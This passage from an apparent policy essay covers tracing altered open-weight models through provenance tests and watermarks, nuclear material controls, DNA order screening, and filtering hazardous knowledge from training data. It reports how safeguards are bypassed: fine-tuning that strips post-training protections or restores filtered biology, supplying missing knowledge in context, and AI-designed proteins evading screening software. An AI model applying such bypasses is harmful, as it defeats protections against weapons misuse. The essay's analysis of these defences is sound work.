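Investigators can sometimes learn where a model came from even when nobody will say who altered it. Before training, a developer fills a model with random numbers, which training then adjusts. Fine-tuning starts from the trained numbers and usually changes them only a little, so the altered model still resembles the original. Two models trained separately would not be expected to resemble each other in such detail.

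Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) turn this into a statistical test in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. A model works the same way if someone reorders its internal units and rearranges the connections to match, so the order that training produced is arbitrary. If two models are unrelated, the units of one should line up with those of the other no better in their actual order than in a random one. If a tester tries 99 random reorderings and the actual order still gives the closest match, the probability of that happening with unrelated models is only 1 in 100. Across all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models, the tests correctly identified every related pair, and they still worked after extensive fine-tuning.

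This method needs both sets of weights, but the test in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) needs only the models' answers. It checks whether a suspect model agrees with its supposed parent significantly more often than unrelated models do. In trials on more than 600 models, the test found 80% to 90% of the derived models, and 90% to 95% of the models it identified as derived really were. It could help trace chatbots like the later versions of WormGPT, whose sellers hid that they were reselling Grok and Mixtral. The models in the trials had at most 4 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for the largest models.

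Provenance tests identify the parent model, not the person who altered it. If investigators learn that a dangerous model descends from Qwen, they know which company released the original, but thousands of people could have made the changes. The result is more useful to the company's critics, or to the company itself if it wants to enforce a licence.

Hosts could also use the tests to recognise a model they had already removed if a fine-tuner uploaded it again from a new account, since its ancestry would be unchanged. The test would have to distinguish the banned model from thousands of harmless ones derived from the same parent, which is harder than identifying the parent. A host could do this for close copies without knowing who uploaded them.

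Watermarks might come closer to identifying a person. Casper and colleagues describe marks that developers can build into a model's weights, some of which identify a single copy. A developer running a limited release could give each tester a slightly different copy and, if one leaked, find out whose it was. For a public release, the developer would have to mark millions of copies and record who received each one. Researchers still struggle to make marks that are both hard to notice and hard to remove. And others can't read a mark until they get hold of the copy, so it can't expose a person who keeps the model to themselves.

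### Controlling the material

Governments faced a similar problem with nuclear terrorists. Disgrace was unlikely to restrain them, so governments concentrated on controlling the material needed for a weapon. A nuclear weapon requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either takes large industrial plants that are expensive and hard to hide.

Countries without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the records against what they find. They measure samples, seal containers and install cameras so they will notice if enough material for a weapon goes missing. The owners must also guard the material. In 2004 the UN Security Council's Resolution 1540 obliged every state to adopt laws and controls to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and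 the materials for making them, away from terrorists and other private groups.

These controls, such as guarded vaults, work even when nobody knows who wants a bomb, and even if that person doesn't care about shame. They have gaps, because the nuclear-armed states keep most of their military material outside international inspection, and police have seized small amounts of weapons-usable material from smugglers since the 1990s. But no terrorist group is known to have acquired enough for a weapon.

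A model's weights are much harder to control in this way. Copying them costs almost nothing and leaves the originals in place, so an inventory would not reveal it. But a model's help is only information. Someone who wants to use that information to make a weapon also needs physical materials and equipment, usually from a person or company that can see the order.

Such checks are useful but limited for conventional explosives. EU law restricts public sales of certain chemicals and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. But these chemicals have many ordinary uses, so sellers have to pick out a few dangerous buyers among many farmers, cleaners and hobbyists. Plutonium has no ordinary buyers, and synthetic DNA falls somewhere between the two, because most of its customers are laboratories but there are many thousands of them.

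### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists routinely order DNA from companies that make it to a specified sequence. A small fraction of possible orders could help someone make a dangerous pathogen or toxin, so many companies screen orders. Software first compares the requested sequence with databases of sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins. The company also checks that the customer exists, belongs to a real institution and has a plausible use for the DNA. If either check raises a concern, a specialist reviews the order and may ask the customer for more information. The company can then refuse the order and alert the authorities, and it keeps records in case investigators need them.

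Someone who asked a local model for help in complete privacy still has to give a DNA company a name, a means of payment and a delivery address, information that the developer of an open model lacks. In the earlier inequality, both o and a therefore rise sharply at purchase. The supplier doesn't need to shame the customer, because it can decline to send the product.

Companies developed most of the screening voluntarily. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which companies founded in 2009, says its members account for about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. All members promise to screen sequences and customers. Reputation probably helps, because a company that supplied an attacker would lose the trust of universities, drug firms and governments.

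The US government has promoted screening mainly through conditions on its funding. A White House framework issued in April 2024 required researchers with federal grants to buy only from companies that screen, but it did not bind private buyers. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then called for federally funded institutions to use suppliers with strong screening, and for suppliers to share information about fraudulent or malicious customers. The United Kingdom published voluntary guidance in 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would legally require companies selling in the EU to screen.

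The 80% figure measures manufacturing capacity and comes from the industry. An attacker who picked a supplier without checking would probably approach one that screens, but an attacker who looked for one that doesn't could choose from the remaining 20%. Raising coverage to 90% would help little if some suppliers that don't screen were still easy to find. A legal duty on every supplier to screen would therefore help more than the last few percentage points suggest, because no supplier could then lawfully sell to the attacker without screening.

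Tests have also found that companies that screen orders can let through some they should catch. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that they had sent 38 suppliers test orders that good screening should have stopped, and that 36 shipped the products. The test showed that a promise to screen is not enough without outside checks. It did not show that an ordinary person could have made a pathogen from what arrived, which would take considerable skill.

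*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) found that AI software for designing proteins could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that some programs for screening DNA orders failed to recognise. The researchers told the programs' makers before publishing, and most of them released improvements that caught many more of the altered versions, though not all. The makers still controlled their programs, whereas the developer of an open-weight model does not control the copies other people have downloaded.

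Some laboratories now own machines that make short pieces of DNA on site. The manufacturer can check a buyer's identity at the sale, but later uses may leave no order for anyone to review. Manufacturers can build screening into the machines, and the American framework of 2024 covered them as well as DNA companies. If machines without screening became common, DNA synthesis would resemble private use of a local AI model.

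Screening also does nothing about weapons that need no synthetic DNA. It is a good safeguard for one route to a biological weapon, but governments would need other checks for chemicals, equipment and pathogens that laboratories already hold.

### Leaving knowledge out of the model

A developer can also remove hazardous material from a model's training data, before there are any users to check. A model that never learned how to make a weapon can't explain it to anyone, whether or not they can be identified.

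Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering whole areas of science or engineering out of training data can produce lasting safeguards, while filtering out narrower topics, or examples of toxic language, does not. Kyle O'Brien and others, whose work they cite, used a multi-stage filter that added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. They chose to filter cautiously, which meant also discarding many harmless documents. Filtering is harder for subjects such as computer security, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

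O'Brien and colleagues tested how well the gap lasted in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on filtered data and then tried to teach them the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. By contrast, Casper and colleagues report that safeguards which developers add after the main training have lasted only several hundred steps at best when other researchers attacked them. (O'Brien is also an author of the review by Casper and colleagues, so its favourable view of filtering is not wholly independent.)

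Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is not much. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable training material could be a bigger obstacle, particularly for someone who doesn't know the subject, but they say nobody has established how big. An expert could also do the work once and publish the result for people who lack the skill.

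A user can also get around a gap in a model's knowledge without training the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model with no knowledge of biological threats could answer questions about them when the researchers gave it a text containing the answers. Many models can now search the web, so a user may not have to find the text. Casper and colleagues suspect that a model which knows nothing about a field will be worse at finding and using such material, as human beginners are, but no one has tested this directly in large models.
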